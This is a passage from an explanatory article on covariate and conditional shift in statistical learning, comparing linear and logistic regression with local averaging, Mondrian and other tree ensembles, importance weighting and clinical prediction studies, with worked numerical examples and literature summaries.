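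If some target inputs lie outside the source support, γ is infinite. A small enough ball around such an input has positive target probability but zero source probability, so no finite exponent satisfies the inequality. This restates the earlier impossibility in terms of local averages.

The transfer exponent depends on the worst point in the target. Pathak and colleagues replaced it with an average over the target, which Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly call the integrated transfer exponent. It is the smallest α for which

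average over target inputs X of 1/P(B(X, h)) ≤ C h^(−α).

The variance of a local average at X is roughly σ²/n times 1/P(B(X, h)), so this condition controls the average variance over the target. Suppose also that the true function f is smooth in the sense that |f(x) − f(z)| ≤ L|x − z|^β for some β between 0 and 1. With β = 1, this is the limit on the slope used earlier. The squared bias is then at most L²h^(2β), and the total error is at most of the order of

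h^(2β) + h^(−α)/n.

The two terms balance when h is about n^(−1/(2β + α)), which gives an error of order n^(−2β/(2β + α)).

With k features spread evenly over a cube and no shift, α equals k. A shift that raises α from 1 to 4 therefore makes a one-feature problem about as hard as an unshifted four-feature problem. For a single feature on the interval from 0 to 1, Pathak and colleagues proved that no method can achieve a better worst-case rate over all shifts with a given α ≥ 1.

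### Two severities of shift

Pathak and colleagues give a family of examples in which the target inputs are uniform on 0 to 1 and the source density is (κ + 1)x^κ, so source data are scarce near zero. For κ above 1, the integrated transfer exponent is κ. The table applies this exponent to functions with a limited slope, for κ = 2 and κ = 4. It also gives the error of a well-specified linear regression, calculated from the trace formula. "Error" means the excess squared error on the target.

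| Source density | Source inputs below 0.1 | Local averaging: error rate | Local averaging: data needed to cut error tenfold | Linear regression: error relative to no shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (no shift) | 10% | n^(−2/3) | 32 times as much | 1 |
| 3x² | 0.1% | n^(−1/2) | 100 times as much | 2.4 |
| 5x⁴ | 0.001% | n^(−1/3) | 1,000 times as much | 5.4 |

For linear regression, ten times as much data cuts the error to a tenth in every row. The shift multiplies this error by a constant, but for local averaging it also makes the error fall more slowly as data are added.

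An example with a known outcome can be much more useful if it comes from the target than from the source. Ignoring constants, the rates imply that 10,000 source examples are as useful as about 1,000 target examples in the second row and about 100 in the third. Target inputs without outcomes are much less useful. Kpotufe and Martinet proved for classification that the best worst-case rate stays the same even if the method is given both exact input distributions.

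The rates in the table apply to a window of the same width everywhere. *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (Zamolodtchikov, 2026) notes that methods can converge faster on this kind of shift if they adapt their window to the local density. Near zero, a wider window takes in more points but adds some bias. Choosing the best width at each input improves the two rates to about n^(−3/5) and n^(−3/7). These rates are consistent with the lower bound of Pathak and colleagues because that bound comes from more irregular distributions, in which the source data thin out in many separate places. "Optimal" in these theorems means that no method does better in the worst case, but a particular shift may be easier.

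Zamolodtchikov also shows that learning can be possible even when the exponents are infinite. Both are infinite whenever inputs have no upper limit, including for shifts that a local method can handle. The paper replaces them with a measure of how much of the target distribution lies where the source density is low. For example, if source and target inputs follow exponential distributions with means 1 and 2, the density ratio grows without limit. For bounded functions with a limited slope, an adaptive nearest-neighbour method still achieves a rate close to n^(−1/2), compared with about n^(−2/3) without the shift. If the target mean is 4, the rate is about n^(−1/4).

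### What researchers have proved about trees

Most of these theorems concern windows or nearest neighbours, but *Classification Tree Pruning Under Covariate Shift* (Galbraith and Kpotufe, 2023) analyses dyadic classification trees. These simple trees repeatedly cut the input space in half, so the leaves at each level are cubes of equal size, and the only choice is how deep to go.

A leaf's prediction is noisy if the leaf contains only a small share P(E) of the source inputs, and the noise matters in proportion to Q(E), the leaf's share of the target inputs. Galbraith and Kpotufe therefore add up Q(E)/P(E) over all leaves that contain target inputs. The aggregate transfer exponent is the rate at which this sum grows as the leaves shrink. It can distinguish between shifts that have the same original transfer exponent. In one of their examples, two source densities on a square both have a transfer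 exponent of 3, but their aggregate exponents are 3 and 4 because the data are scarce over a larger region in the second case.

For classification, scarce training data matters mostly near the decision boundary, where the probability of one class crosses one half. Elsewhere, a rough estimate is usually enough to pick the right class. Galbraith and Kpotufe therefore measure the shift only near the boundary in their main theorem. The theorem applies to a procedure that chooses the tree depth using a large source sample and a small target sample, without knowing how severe the shift is. Cross-validation on the target sample alone would be too noisy for this choice.

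In November 2026, Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly extended the theory to ensembles of Mondrian trees, which place their splits at random, independently of the data. With one feature, the distance from an input to the nearest split on either side follows an exponential distribution, so very short distances are common and some cells are tiny. Where source data are scarce, a tiny cell will probably contain no training points.

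Several trees make this less likely, because an input is in a different cell in each tree and the ensemble can use the training points in all of them. Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly measure the severity of a shift by the average of 1/P(U), where U is the union of the cells that contain a target input. For the family of source densities in the table, with a whole number κ above 1, they proved two results about an ensemble of M trees:

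- If M is at most κ, this average is infinite.
- If M is at least κ + 2, the ensemble achieves the minimax rate of n^(−2β/(2β + κ)), provided that M does not grow too fast and the user sets the fineness of the partitions correctly.

For the density 3x², the average is infinite with one or two trees, and four are enough for the optimal rate. For 5x⁴, it is infinite with up to four trees, and six are enough for the optimal rate. More severe shifts therefore require larger ensembles, though still much smaller than ordinary random forests.

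The infinite average means that one way of bounding the variance fails for a single Mondrian tree, but the tree may still perform well. Its actual error stays finite because the estimator predicts zero when it finds no training points. The bound for larger ensembles becomes looser as M grows, so it does not show that hundreds of trees are better than ten.

The theorem does not cover the random forests that most people use. Its proof requires splits that are independent of the training data, but standard forests use that data to choose their splits. Every leaf of a standard tree also contains at least one point from the sample used to build the tree, so empty cells, a central difficulty for Mondrian trees, don't arise in the same way. Leaves tend to be wider where data are scarce, which may help, as it does for the adaptive windows. Standard forests also give each tree's prediction equal weight,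 whereas the ensemble in the proof pools the training points from all the cells, so a cell with more points counts for more. None of these results on trees applies to gradient boosting.

Ensembling also does not help with extrapolation in this theory. Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly assume that the source support contains the whole target support.

### Inside and outside the support

Inside the source support, theory gives reason to expect linear models to cope better with rare inputs, but only while data are limited or the linear form is correct. If the true relationship curves slightly, a linear model's error levels off above zero as data increase, while the error of a local average keeps falling and eventually becomes smaller.

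A shift can delay this crossover. Suppose that the linear model's excess error levels off at 0.01, and set the constants in the rates for local averaging to 1. With uniform source data, the local average becomes more accurate than the linear model at about 1,000 examples. With the source density 3x², this takes about 10,000 examples, and with 5x⁴ about a million. Real constants would change these figures, and the level at which the linear model stops improving would also depend on the shift. Still, the same two models could rank differently on a small dataset and a large one, even though the relationship between inputs and outcome never changes.

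More source data cannot determine which model predicts better outside the support. If y = 2x continues to hold beyond x = 10, the fitted line is exactly right at x = 15. If the relationship instead turns downwards at x = 10 with a slope of −3, the steepest that the slope limit of 3 allows, the true value at x = 15 is 5. The line is then off by 25, and a tree with very small leaves is off by about 15.

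## How does a linear model go wrong under covariate shift?

When a straight line only approximates the true relationship, the line that fits best depends on where the inputs lie. A line fitted to the training data can therefore predict poorly after the inputs shift, even if the relationship stays the same and the training data are unlimited.

Suppose the true relationship is y = x², without noise. If the inputs are uniform on 0 to 1, the line with the smallest mean squared error is y = x − 1/6. If they are uniform on 1 to 2, it is y = 3x − 13/6. In general, the best slope for inputs uniform on a to b is a + b, which is the slope of the curve at the midpoint. Each line fits its own interval well, with a mean squared error of 1/180, or about 0.006, so a test on source data would give little sign that the line fits poorly elsewhere.

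Lin and colleagues note that the coefficients of the best linear approximation can change when the values of the inputs or their frequencies change. An analyst who fits one regression to the source and another to the target could therefore wrongly conclude from the slopes of 1 and 3 that the relationship has changed, although P(Y|X) is the same in both.

### When a wrong line beats a flat prediction

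Suppose the source inputs for y = x² run from 0 to 1 and the target inputs from 1 to 2. A line fitted to the source has a mean squared error of about 1.34 on the target, about 240 times its source error. A tree with very small leaves predicts about 1 throughout the target and has an error of 2.53. The curve rises by 3 between x = 1 and x = 2, so the line's slope of 1 is far too low, but the tree's slope of 0 is further off.

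The tree does better on two other curves. The first is min(2x, 20), which rises steadily to 20 and then stays flat. On inputs from 0 to 10 the data lie exactly on a line, so linear regression fits y = 2x, and no test on the source data could reveal the ceiling. The second is 4x(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5 and then falls back to 0. On the rising half, the best-fitting line is y = 2x + 1/6.

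| True relationship | Training inputs | New input | Truth | Line | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 0 to 1 | 2 | 4 | 1.83 | 1 |
| min(2x, 20) | 0 to 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 19 |
| 4x(1 − x) | 0 to 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 2.17 | 1 |

The tree in the second row has a last leaf that runs from 9 to 10, and the other two have very small leaves.

On the third curve, the line's mean squared error for inputs from 0.5 to 1 is 1.34, the same as for x² on inputs from 1 to 2. Both curves bend away from their lines by the same amount, one upwards and the other downwards. The tree's error is 2.53 for x² but only 0.20 for the third curve.

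If we ignore small errors at the edge of the training data, the tree predicts no change beyond the edge, while the line predicts a change equal to its slope times the distance from the edge. The line is closer to the truth if the true change has the same sign as the line's predicted change and is more than half as large. If the ceiling in the second example began at x = 12.5, the truth at x = 15 would be 25. The line would predict 30 and a tree with very small leaves would predict 20, so both would be off by 5.

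The line can therefore beat a flat prediction even with the wrong slope, as long as the trend keeps its direction and lasts for a good part of the distance. A steepening trend also favours the line, because the flat prediction then falls even further short.

Adding x² as a second feature would fix the first and third examples completely, since both curves are weighted sums of x and x². It would not help with the ceiling, because the training data contain no bend. The extra feature also makes the predictions more sensitive to noise. With 100 training inputs spread evenly from 0 to 10, the standard error rises from 0.36 to 1.28 noise standard deviations at x = 15, and from 1.6 to 27 at x = 50.

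### Errors that grow without limit

When the true function is min(2x, 20), the line is off by 10 at x = 15, by 180 at x = 100 and by 1,980 at x = 1,000. The tree is off by 1 at all three. If the trend had continued, the tree's error would have grown without limit instead. But many outcomes, such as exam scores and percentages, are bounded, and for these only the line's error can grow without limit.

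A few distant inputs can then dominate the average error. Suppose one target input in 1,000 lies at x = 100 and the rest between 0 and 10, where the line is exact. The line's mean squared error is about 32. A tree with leaves one unit wide is slightly wrong almost everywhere, but its mean squared error is only 0.33.

In a famous case of linear extrapolation, Tatem, Guerra and colleagues (2004) fitted straight lines to the winning times in the men's and women's Olympic 100 metres over the previous century (*Momentous sprint at the 2156 Olympics?*, *Nature*). They found no evidence that more complicated curves fitted significantly better. The extrapolated lines cross just before the 2156 Games, when a woman would win in 8.079 seconds and a man in 8.098. The 95% interval for the crossing ran from 2064 to 2788.

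Rice (2004), in *Sprint research runs into a credibility gap*, replied that the same analysis implied times below zero seconds in about 2636. The published figures support this date, since the women's line falls by about 0.017 seconds a year and so reaches zero about 480 years after 2156. Tatem was not entirely serious about the original projection and, according to HealthDay's *Women Will Outsprint Men at 100 Meters -- Maybe*, acknowledged that it was a back-of-the-envelope exercise.

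The lines did reasonably well when extrapolated a short way. Calling Bullshit's *The gender gap in 100-meter dash times*, a case study from a website about misleading uses of data, compared them with the winning times from the next three Games and found that every time fell within the original intervals. Adding the new results barely changed the men's line. The women's times were slower than predicted, and refitting their line made the predicted crossing more than 80 years later.

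Researchers disagree about whether the gap between men and women in running is still closing. Rohrer (2024), in *Researcher bias and the enduring gap*, found that the average gap between men's and women's world records in Olympic running events was 10.2% in 1990 and 11.2% in 2024. *The gap between elite female and male runners continues to shrink* found that, in performances by elite athletes since 2001, women had continued to gain on men at all distances from 60 metres to the marathon.

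Rohrer also points out a problem with the choice of scale. An earlier letter to *Nature*, by Whipp and Ward in 1992, extrapolated running speeds along a straight line, whereas Tatem and colleagues extrapolated times. Speed and time cannot both change linearly, because one is inversely proportional to the other. If women's speed increased steadily at the rate that the fitted line implies for 2008, it would double by 2636, giving a time of about 5.3 seconds, whereas the line for times gives zero. Over a few decades, the two assumptions give almost the same results.

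A tree trained on the same results would miss any further improvement, but it would never predict an impossible time.

### Why logistic regression becomes more confident with distance

Logistic regression cannot predict an impossible probability, but it can become too confident far from the training data. Its weighted sum z keeps rising or falling as an input moves away in any direction that affects z, so the predicted probability approaches 0 or 1.

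A hypothetical trial tests doses of a drug from 0 to 10 mg and records whether each patient has a side effect. The fitted logistic model is z = −4 + 0.4 × dose, where z is the log-odds of a side effect. This gives a probability of 2% at 0 mg and 50% at 10 mg. The model also predicts 98% at 20 mg and 99.97% at 30 mg, although no patient took more than 10 mg.

Suppose the true risk follows this curve up to 10 mg and then stays at 50% because the remaining patients are immune. At 30 mg the logistic model's average log loss is 4.0, and it rises by 0.2 with each further milligram. A tree whose last leaf covers 8 to 10 mg predicts about 40% at every higher dose, so its log loss stays at 0.71. If the true risk instead continues along the logistic curve, the tree's loss at 30 mg is 0.91 and the logistic model's is almost zero. At that dose, the logistic model's loss is therefore about 0.9 lower than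 the tree's if the curve continues, but about 3.3 higher if the risk levels off.

A tree can also be overconfident if its outermost leaf contains only one class, but its confidence does not increase with distance from the training data. Penalising large weights slows the growth of logistic regression's confidence but does not stop it. Logistic regression can also become overconfident because of the small weights that irrelevant features receive by chance. If such a feature has a weight of 0.05, a shift of 100 multiplies or divides the predicted odds by about 150, depending on the direction of the shift.

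### Correlated features that come apart

A linear model can fail even when every feature stays within its training range. Suppose a house's price depends on its floor area but not on its number of rooms, and these two features have a correlation of 0.99 in the source. In the target, which includes open-plan lofts and divided student houses, they are uncorrelated. For simplicity, both features have mean 0 and variance 1 in both the source and the target.

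Area and rooms vary almost entirely together in the source data, so the model can estimate the sum of their weights precisely but not how to divide it between them. The second moment is 1.99 along the direction in which the features rise together and 0.01 along the direction in which one rises as the other falls. In the target, both second moments are 1. By the trace formula for a well-specified linear model, the two slopes contribute 1/1.99 + 1/0.01, or about 100, to the error, compared with 2 if there were no shift. The model would need about 50 times as much data to reduce the slopes' contribution to what it would be without the shift.

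Ridge regression with a fixed penalty strength makes this kind of error even with unlimited data. If the outcome equals the area exactly and the penalty is 0.1, ridge regression assigns a weight of 0.52 to area and 0.43 to rooms. The resulting error is only 0.6% of the outcome's variance in the source, where the two features are almost interchangeable, but 41% in the target.

Trees have the same problem. A forest restricted to one randomly chosen feature at each split has to use the number of rooms about half the time. If nobody recorded the area, the relationship between rooms and price would differ between source and target, which is conditional shift.

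### What importance weighting repairs

Importance weighting moves the fitted line towards the line that best fits the target. Suppose 90% of the source inputs lie between 0 and 1 and 10% between 1 and 2, while the target has the opposite proportions. Inputs are evenly spread within each interval, and the relationship is again y = x². The density ratio is 1/9 on the lower interval and 9 on the upper one.

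An analyst can also weaken the correction by raising the density ratio to a power between 0 and 1. The table compares no weighting, the square root of the ratio and the full ratio. The last column shows how many equally weighted examples would estimate an average as precisely as 1,000 weighted ones, if the noise is the same everywhere.

| Power | Weights (lower, upper) | Slope | Target error, unlimited data | Value of 1,000 examples |
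|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1 | 1.62 | 0.26 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 1/3, 3 | 2.00 | 0.09 | 360 |
| 1 | 1/9, 9 | 2.38 | 0.06 | 123 |

Full weighting gives the best line for the target and removes about three quarters of the error. The remaining error of 0.06 comes from the curve, which a straight line can't fit but a tree could, even without weights.

The drawback of weighting is higher variance. With full weights, a tenth of the examples carry nine tenths of the total weight, so noise in those few outcomes strongly affects the fit. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, point out that a shift in an irrelevant feature can add to this variance even when the analyst knows the exact density ratio. These effects multiply across independent features, so ten irrelevant features that each raise the average squared weight by a factor of 1.5 together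 raise it by a factor of 58. Jiao and colleagues reduce the problem by learning a small set of features that predict the outcome, then computing the weights from those alone.

### When weighting is worth its cost

*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) shows that, for large samples, weighting by the density ratio is best if the model is misspecified, and equal weights are best if it is well-specified. For moderate samples, the best weighting lies in between, and Shimodaira selects it with a criterion that estimates the expected loss.

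Ge and colleagues proved that unweighted maximum likelihood is optimal for well-specified models. They also showed that when the model is misspecified, the unweighted fit can converge to the wrong answer while the weighted fit converges to the right one. Their guarantee for the weighted fit requires an upper limit on the density ratio, but their theorem for the unweighted fit does not. Their proof that weighting is optimal covers only certain specially constructed problems.

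Flexible models need weights less often, but they can still need them. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) analyses kernel ridge regression, which ranges from linear to highly flexible depending on the kernel. As data accumulate, the fit approaches the best approximation in its model class, but the weights determine for which inputs that approximation is best. If the class contains the true function, every choice of weights leads to the same answer. Otherwise, the data generally have to be weighted by the density ratio for the fit to reach the best approximation for the target. Gogolashvili and colleagues also proved that capping very large weights can speed up convergence.

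The same reasoning suggests that weighting the training examples matters less for deep trees than for linear models. If a tree grows until each leaf holds a single training example, weighting can change where the splits fall, but each leaf still predicts that example's outcome.

In small samples, the variance added by weighting can outweigh its benefit. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, simulated a slightly curved relationship and fitted linear models to between 50 and 200 examples. Ordinary least squares did well when the sample was small and the noise large, and stronger weighting became more competitive as the noise fell.

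They also predicted the birth weights of American babies born in 2024 with models trained on 2016 births, using about 20 characteristics of the mother, pregnancy and child. Full weighting had the highest average error of ten methods at all four sample sizes. With 50 training births, its squared error was 0.0142 kg² above that of the best method in each run, compared with 0.0112 for ordinary least squares. Their own method, which averages the fits from several powers of the density ratio, had the lowest figure, 0.0103. The difference between full weighting and ordinary least squares shrank to 0.0001 kg² with 200 births. Some of the relationships between these characteristics and birth weight may also have changed between 2016 and 2024, so this is not a pure test of covariate shift.

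### Why weighting cannot help outside the support

If the source inputs run from 0 to 1 and the target inputs from 1 to 2, the target density is zero at every training example. Every weight is zero, so every line has zero weighted error. The theorems for weighting exclude this case by assuming that the source support covers the target support.

When the source and target partly overlap, weighting fits the line to the overlap and extrapolates from there. Suppose y = x² and the target runs from 0.5 to 1.5. Weighting discards the source examples below 0.5, which raises the slope from 1 to 1.5, closer to the target's best slope of 2, and reduces the target error from 0.15 to 0.04. This works because the curve keeps getting steeper, so its slope near the edge of the source data predicts the slope beyond it better than the average slope does. For a wavy relationship, the slope near the edge could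 be the worse predictor.

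## Does simplicity help when the relationship itself changes?

Apart from extrapolation, another argument for linear models is their simplicity. A flexible model can learn thresholds and interactions that hold only in the hospital, region or period that the data came from. A linear model cannot represent these patterns, so its predictions cannot depend on them in a setting where they fail.

When the relationship between the inputs and the target changes (conditional shift), a linear model can do well because it was too simple to learn a pattern that a tree learned and still applies after the pattern has stopped holding. This can happen even if the distribution of the inputs stays the same. People often confuse this argument with the one about extrapolation, where a linear model does well because it continues a trend beyond the data and a tree does not. The two arguments rely on different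 mechanisms, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

### When the linear model wins

Suppose two hospitals want to predict how long patients will stay, and they record only whether each patient came by ambulance and whether they arrived at night. The four combinations are equally common at both hospitals. A tree and a linear regression are trained on unlimited data from hospital 1. The table gives the average stay in days, relative to each hospital's overall average.

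| Arrival | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Linear prediction | Tree prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance, night | 3 | 2.3 | 2 | 3 |
| Ambulance, day | −1 | −0.3 | 0 | −1 |
| No ambulance, night | −1 | −0.3 | 0 | −1 |
| No ambulance, day | −1 | −1.7 | −2 | −1 |

At hospital 1 the tree is exactly right and the linear model is off by one day in every row, so their excess squared errors are 0 and 1. At hospital 2 the tree is off by 0.7 days and the linear model by 0.3, so their excess squared errors are 0.49 and 0.09. If "yes" is coded as 1 and "no" as −1, the averages are x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ at hospital 1 and x₁ + x₂ + 0.3x₁x₂ at hospital 2, so the interaction is only 30% as large at hospital 2.

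Lin and colleagues prove a general version of this result, their Proposition 1, under four assumptions:

1. The inputs have the same distribution in the source and the target.
2. The same set of linear predictors is available in both.
3. The average outcome for given inputs is ℓ(X) + gₛ(X) in the source and ℓ(X) + gₜ(X) in the target. The linear part ℓ is the same in both. The nonlinear parts gₛ and gₜ may differ, and neither contains anything that a linear function could capture.
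4. Actual outcomes equal this average plus noise, which has mean zero for any given inputs.

They compare an ideal flexible predictor, ℓ + gₛ, with an ideal linear one, ℓ. Let ‖g‖² be the average of g(X)², and let ⟨gₛ, gₜ⟩ be the average of gₛ(X)gₜ(X). On the target, the linear predictor misses gₜ and the flexible one misses gₜ − gₛ, so their excess errors are

linear: ‖gₜ‖²

flexible: ‖gₜ − gₛ‖² = ‖gₜ‖² − 2⟨gₛ, gₜ⟩ + ‖gₛ‖².

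The flexible predictor's error is therefore larger by ‖gₛ‖² − 2⟨gₛ, gₜ⟩. This is positive, and the linear predictor wins, when

A = ⟨gₛ, gₜ⟩ / ‖gₛ‖² < 1/2.

The overlap A measures how much of the source's nonlinear pattern remains in the target. In the hospital example it is 0.3, so the difference in error is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4. A negative A means the pattern has reversed. If the target also has a new nonlinear pattern unrelated to the old one, it adds the same error to both predictors, so the difference does not change.

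If neither the relationship nor the inputs change, A is 1 and the flexible predictor's error is lower by ‖gₛ‖². If the inputs change, the proposition no longer applies, and the best line can change too, as it did for y = x².

### Adding estimation error

With finite data, both models also make estimation errors. Let V_F and V_L be the average squared size of these errors for the flexible and the linear model. Lin and colleagues show that the linear model then has the lower expected error when

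A < 1/2 + (V_F − V_L) / (2‖gₛ‖²).

If ‖gₛ‖² is 1, V_F is 0.5 and V_L is 0.1, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.7. If V_F exceeds V_L by more than ‖gₛ‖², the threshold is above 1, and the linear model does better even when nothing has changed, because the other model overfits.

The formula assumes that each model's estimation errors are unrelated, on average, to the pattern it misses on the target. Lin and colleagues call this a strong assumption. A penalised flexible model can violate it by systematically learning a weaker version of gₛ, which helps if the pattern is also weaker in the target.

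### Where unstable rules come from

Unrecorded factors can produce such patterns. Suppose the length of stay depends on how ill a patient is, U, which the data do not include:

Y = ℓ₀(X) + aU + noise.

A model with only X as input has to estimate U from X, so its best prediction is ℓ₀(X) + a × E[U|X], where E[U|X] is the average severity among patients with the same recorded features. Hospital 1 might send its milder ambulance cases elsewhere at night, which would make "ambulance at night" a sign of severe illness. If hospital 2 does this less often, "ambulance at night" is a weaker sign of severity there, even though severity lengthens a stay by the same amount at both hospitals.

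The missing information causes the problem only if the link between X and U changes between settings. When that link changes, the linear model is unaffected only if the linear part of the link stays the same.

Measurement error is one reason nonlinear patterns may be more fragile. Lin and colleagues consider a true state and a measurement of it that are jointly normal with correlation r, both scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. If a relationship is split into components of degree 1, 2, 3 and so on, measurement error multiplies the component of degree k by rᵏ.

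Suppose the correlation is 0.9 at the source and 0.6 at the target, where the instrument is worse. The linear component then keeps 0.6/0.9, or 67%, of its source strength, but the quadratic component keeps only 44% and the cubic 30%. By the one-half rule, the linear component is still worth using at full strength, while the other two do more harm than good. If the target has the better instrument, every component is stronger at the target than at the source, and all of them are worth keeping.

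### Unstable rules can be linear too

*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Their effect on blood pressure should be much the same everywhere. But doctors give them to severely ill patients, so their use is also associated with higher mortality, and the strength of this association can change with a hospital's treatment policy. A linear model can learn the association as easily as a tree can.

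Their experiment suggests this matters in practice. They used data on 400,000 patients from nine intensive care databases in the United States, Europe and China, and tested models on databases left out of training. Their method, anchor regression, penalises a model when its average error differs between the training databases, which discourages it from relying on relationships that vary between them. They applied it to linear models and, in a new version, to boosted trees.

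When the models predicted creatinine, a marker of kidney function, a day ahead, the penalty reduced the linear model's squared error by about 1% to 3% on three of the databases. It reduced the boosted trees' error by about 1% on four databases and 3% on data from a Chinese children's hospital. These gains are more substantial than they look, because on some databases a model trained only on local patients needed about twice as many of them to match the improved model. The penalty apparently removed some unstable relationships from both the linear models and the tree ensembles.

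The improvement was uneven and depended on the strength of the penalty. Cross-validation across the training databases usually selected a mild penalty, which Londschien and colleagues consider too weak for the most unusual hospitals.

Discarding nonlinear patterns also makes predictions worse when those patterns are stable. In an example from Lin and colleagues, the outcome follows sin(X) in every setting, so a straight line underfits everywhere.

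A modeller can also keep part of a nonlinear pattern. If a model uses a share b of gₛ, its excess error is (A − b)²‖gₛ‖², plus the error from any new pattern in the target. The linear model is the case b = 0. In the hospital example, keeping 30% of the interaction reduces the excess error to zero, and keeping any share between 0 and 60% gives a lower error than the linear model.

An analyst cannot determine the right share from the source data alone, because those data contain no information about A. With some outcomes from the target, the analyst could estimate A by regressing the linear model's errors on the difference between the two models' predictions and taking the slope.

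### Older versions of the argument

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) is a well-known defence of very simple prediction rules. An improper linear model is a weighted sum whose weights are not fitted to the outcome. The simplest version puts all the features on a common scale, gives each the sign an expert would expect, and weights them equally. Dawes compared this version with ordinary regression, cross-validated so that its score reflects performance on new cases. The table gives the correlation between predictions and outcomes on three datasets.

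| Prediction | Cases | Features | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 861 | 11 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades, Illinois | 90 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of students, Oregon | 111 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Regression did better than equal weights only on the largest dataset. According to Dawes, fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per feature to do better than equal ones. This supports the part of the argument about estimation error, but it doesn't test whether simple rules still work when the setting changes. Both methods are also linear, so the comparison doesn't show how linear models perform against tree ensembles.

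*Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (Hand, 2006) comes much closer to the modern argument. Hand expected the broad features of a population to persist while the fine details, which only complex models capture, would change. To illustrate this, he trained a decision tree and a linear classifier on 2,500 customers who had taken out two-year loans from a British bank, then tested both on a long sequence of other customers.

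The tree did better at first, but its lead began to fade around the 40,000th customer. That was also roughly when the bank could have started using the models, since it had to wait two years to learn how the training loans turned out. Hand reports that the lead shrank, not that the linear model clearly won. The example involves a single tree, and the mix of customers may have changed as well as their behaviour.

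In *Comment*, a response to Hand's paper, Stine agreed with many of his criticisms but had expected more examples of complex models failing. In *Rejoinder*, Hand accepted that statisticians have good methods for dealing with such drift, but asked how often anyone builds them into a classifier.

### What clinical comparisons show

Many medical studies compare logistic regression with more flexible methods. Most report the AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the outcome than to one without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

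Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*, analysed 282 comparisons between machine learning and logistic regression from 58 of the 71 studies they reviewed. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference in AUC, on the log-odds scale, was zero (95% interval −0.18 to 0.18). In the other 137, machine learning was ahead by 0.34, which would raise an AUC of 0.75 to about 0.81. A common source of bias was tuning a model on the same data used to test it.

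This review provides little evidence about shift, although people cite it in support of simple models. Only seven of its 71 studies used any external validation, mostly by testing on later patients. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, add that the review did not examine how the result depended on sample size or the number of features. Clinical datasets are often small and noisy, with few features and nearly linear relationships, which all favour logistic regression even without a shift.

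Proposition 1 also gives a reason to expect small differences at new hospitals when the nonlinear part is small. If that part disappears on the target, the flexible model loses there exactly what it gained on the source. It can lose more only if the nonlinear pattern reverses or estimation errors are large.

John, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of deep learning and conventional methods for disease onset prediction*, trained models on six databases to predict dementia, lung cancer and bipolar disorder, and validated them across eleven databases from North America, Europe and Asia. Logistic regression and XGBoost, a gradient boosting program, did not differ significantly. Both ranked above two kinds of neural network on external data, although the four methods had not differed significantly on internal tests. This fits the idea that some flexible models transfer badly, but it doesn't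 show that linear models transfer better than boosted trees. The neural networks' disadvantage disappeared among models trained on the two largest databases, which suggests that a shortage of data was part of the cause.

Four recent studies of individual conditions give mixed results:

- *Construction and validation of a 28-day mortality prediction model for refeeding syndrome* (2026) predicted deaths among critically ill patients and tested the models on an American database and at a separate hospital.
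- *Peripheral endocrine–nutritional machine learning signature predicts short-term response to neoadjuvant immunochemotherapy* (2026) predicted how patients with gastric cancer would respond to treatment.
- *Biomarker-integrated machine learning models for predicting treatment-related bowel dysfunction* (2026) concerned patients who had undergone surgery for rectal cancer.
- *Machine learning-based prediction model and web calculator for postoperative LDVT* (2025) predicted thrombosis after surgery for colorectal cancer.

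The table gives the AUC on external patients.

| External patients | Logistic regression | Random forest | XGBoost | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refeeding syndrome, American database | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.76 | – |
| Refeeding syndrome, separate hospital | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.75 | – |
| Gastric cancer | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Rectal cancer | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Colorectal cancer | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

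Logistic regression beat every tree ensemble in two of the five rows, and at least one ensemble beat it in the other three. Most of the differences are small. The exception is the random forest that fell to 0.58 on the American database but matched logistic regression at the separate hospital.

In the gastric cancer study, the tree ensembles' AUC fell by 0.18 to 0.20 between training and external data, while logistic regression's fell by only 0.04. But the ensembles had nearly memorised their training data, with AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99, so much of their drop may be due to overfitting rather than shift. Logistic regression had a slightly higher AUC on the external patients (0.830) than on the internal test set (0.816).

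Two meta-analyses from 2026 lean towards machine learning. For coronary artery disease, *Comparing machine learning models and traditional approaches* found that machine learning had an AUC 0.10 higher than traditional approaches in externally validated studies (95% interval 0.01 to 0.21), though results varied enormously between studies. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak*, on a complication of gastric cancer surgery, reports pooled external AUCs of 0.85 for two machine learning models and 0.78 for four regression models. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), and it could also be due to differences between patients, because the models were tested in different studies.

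None of these studies isolates conditional shift, since new hospitals also have a different mix of patients. AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients, so it can stay high even when the predicted risks are all too high or too low.

Studies also conflict on how accurate the predicted risks are. The 2025 review *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* cites work by Iwagami and colleagues in which boosted trees deteriorated more than logistic regression at new hospitals in a later period. It also cites Peng and colleagues, who tested mortality models at a separate dialysis centre, where XGBoost kept an AUC of 0.892 while logistic regression overestimated the risk.

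## Which model wins when a whole region of the data is held out?

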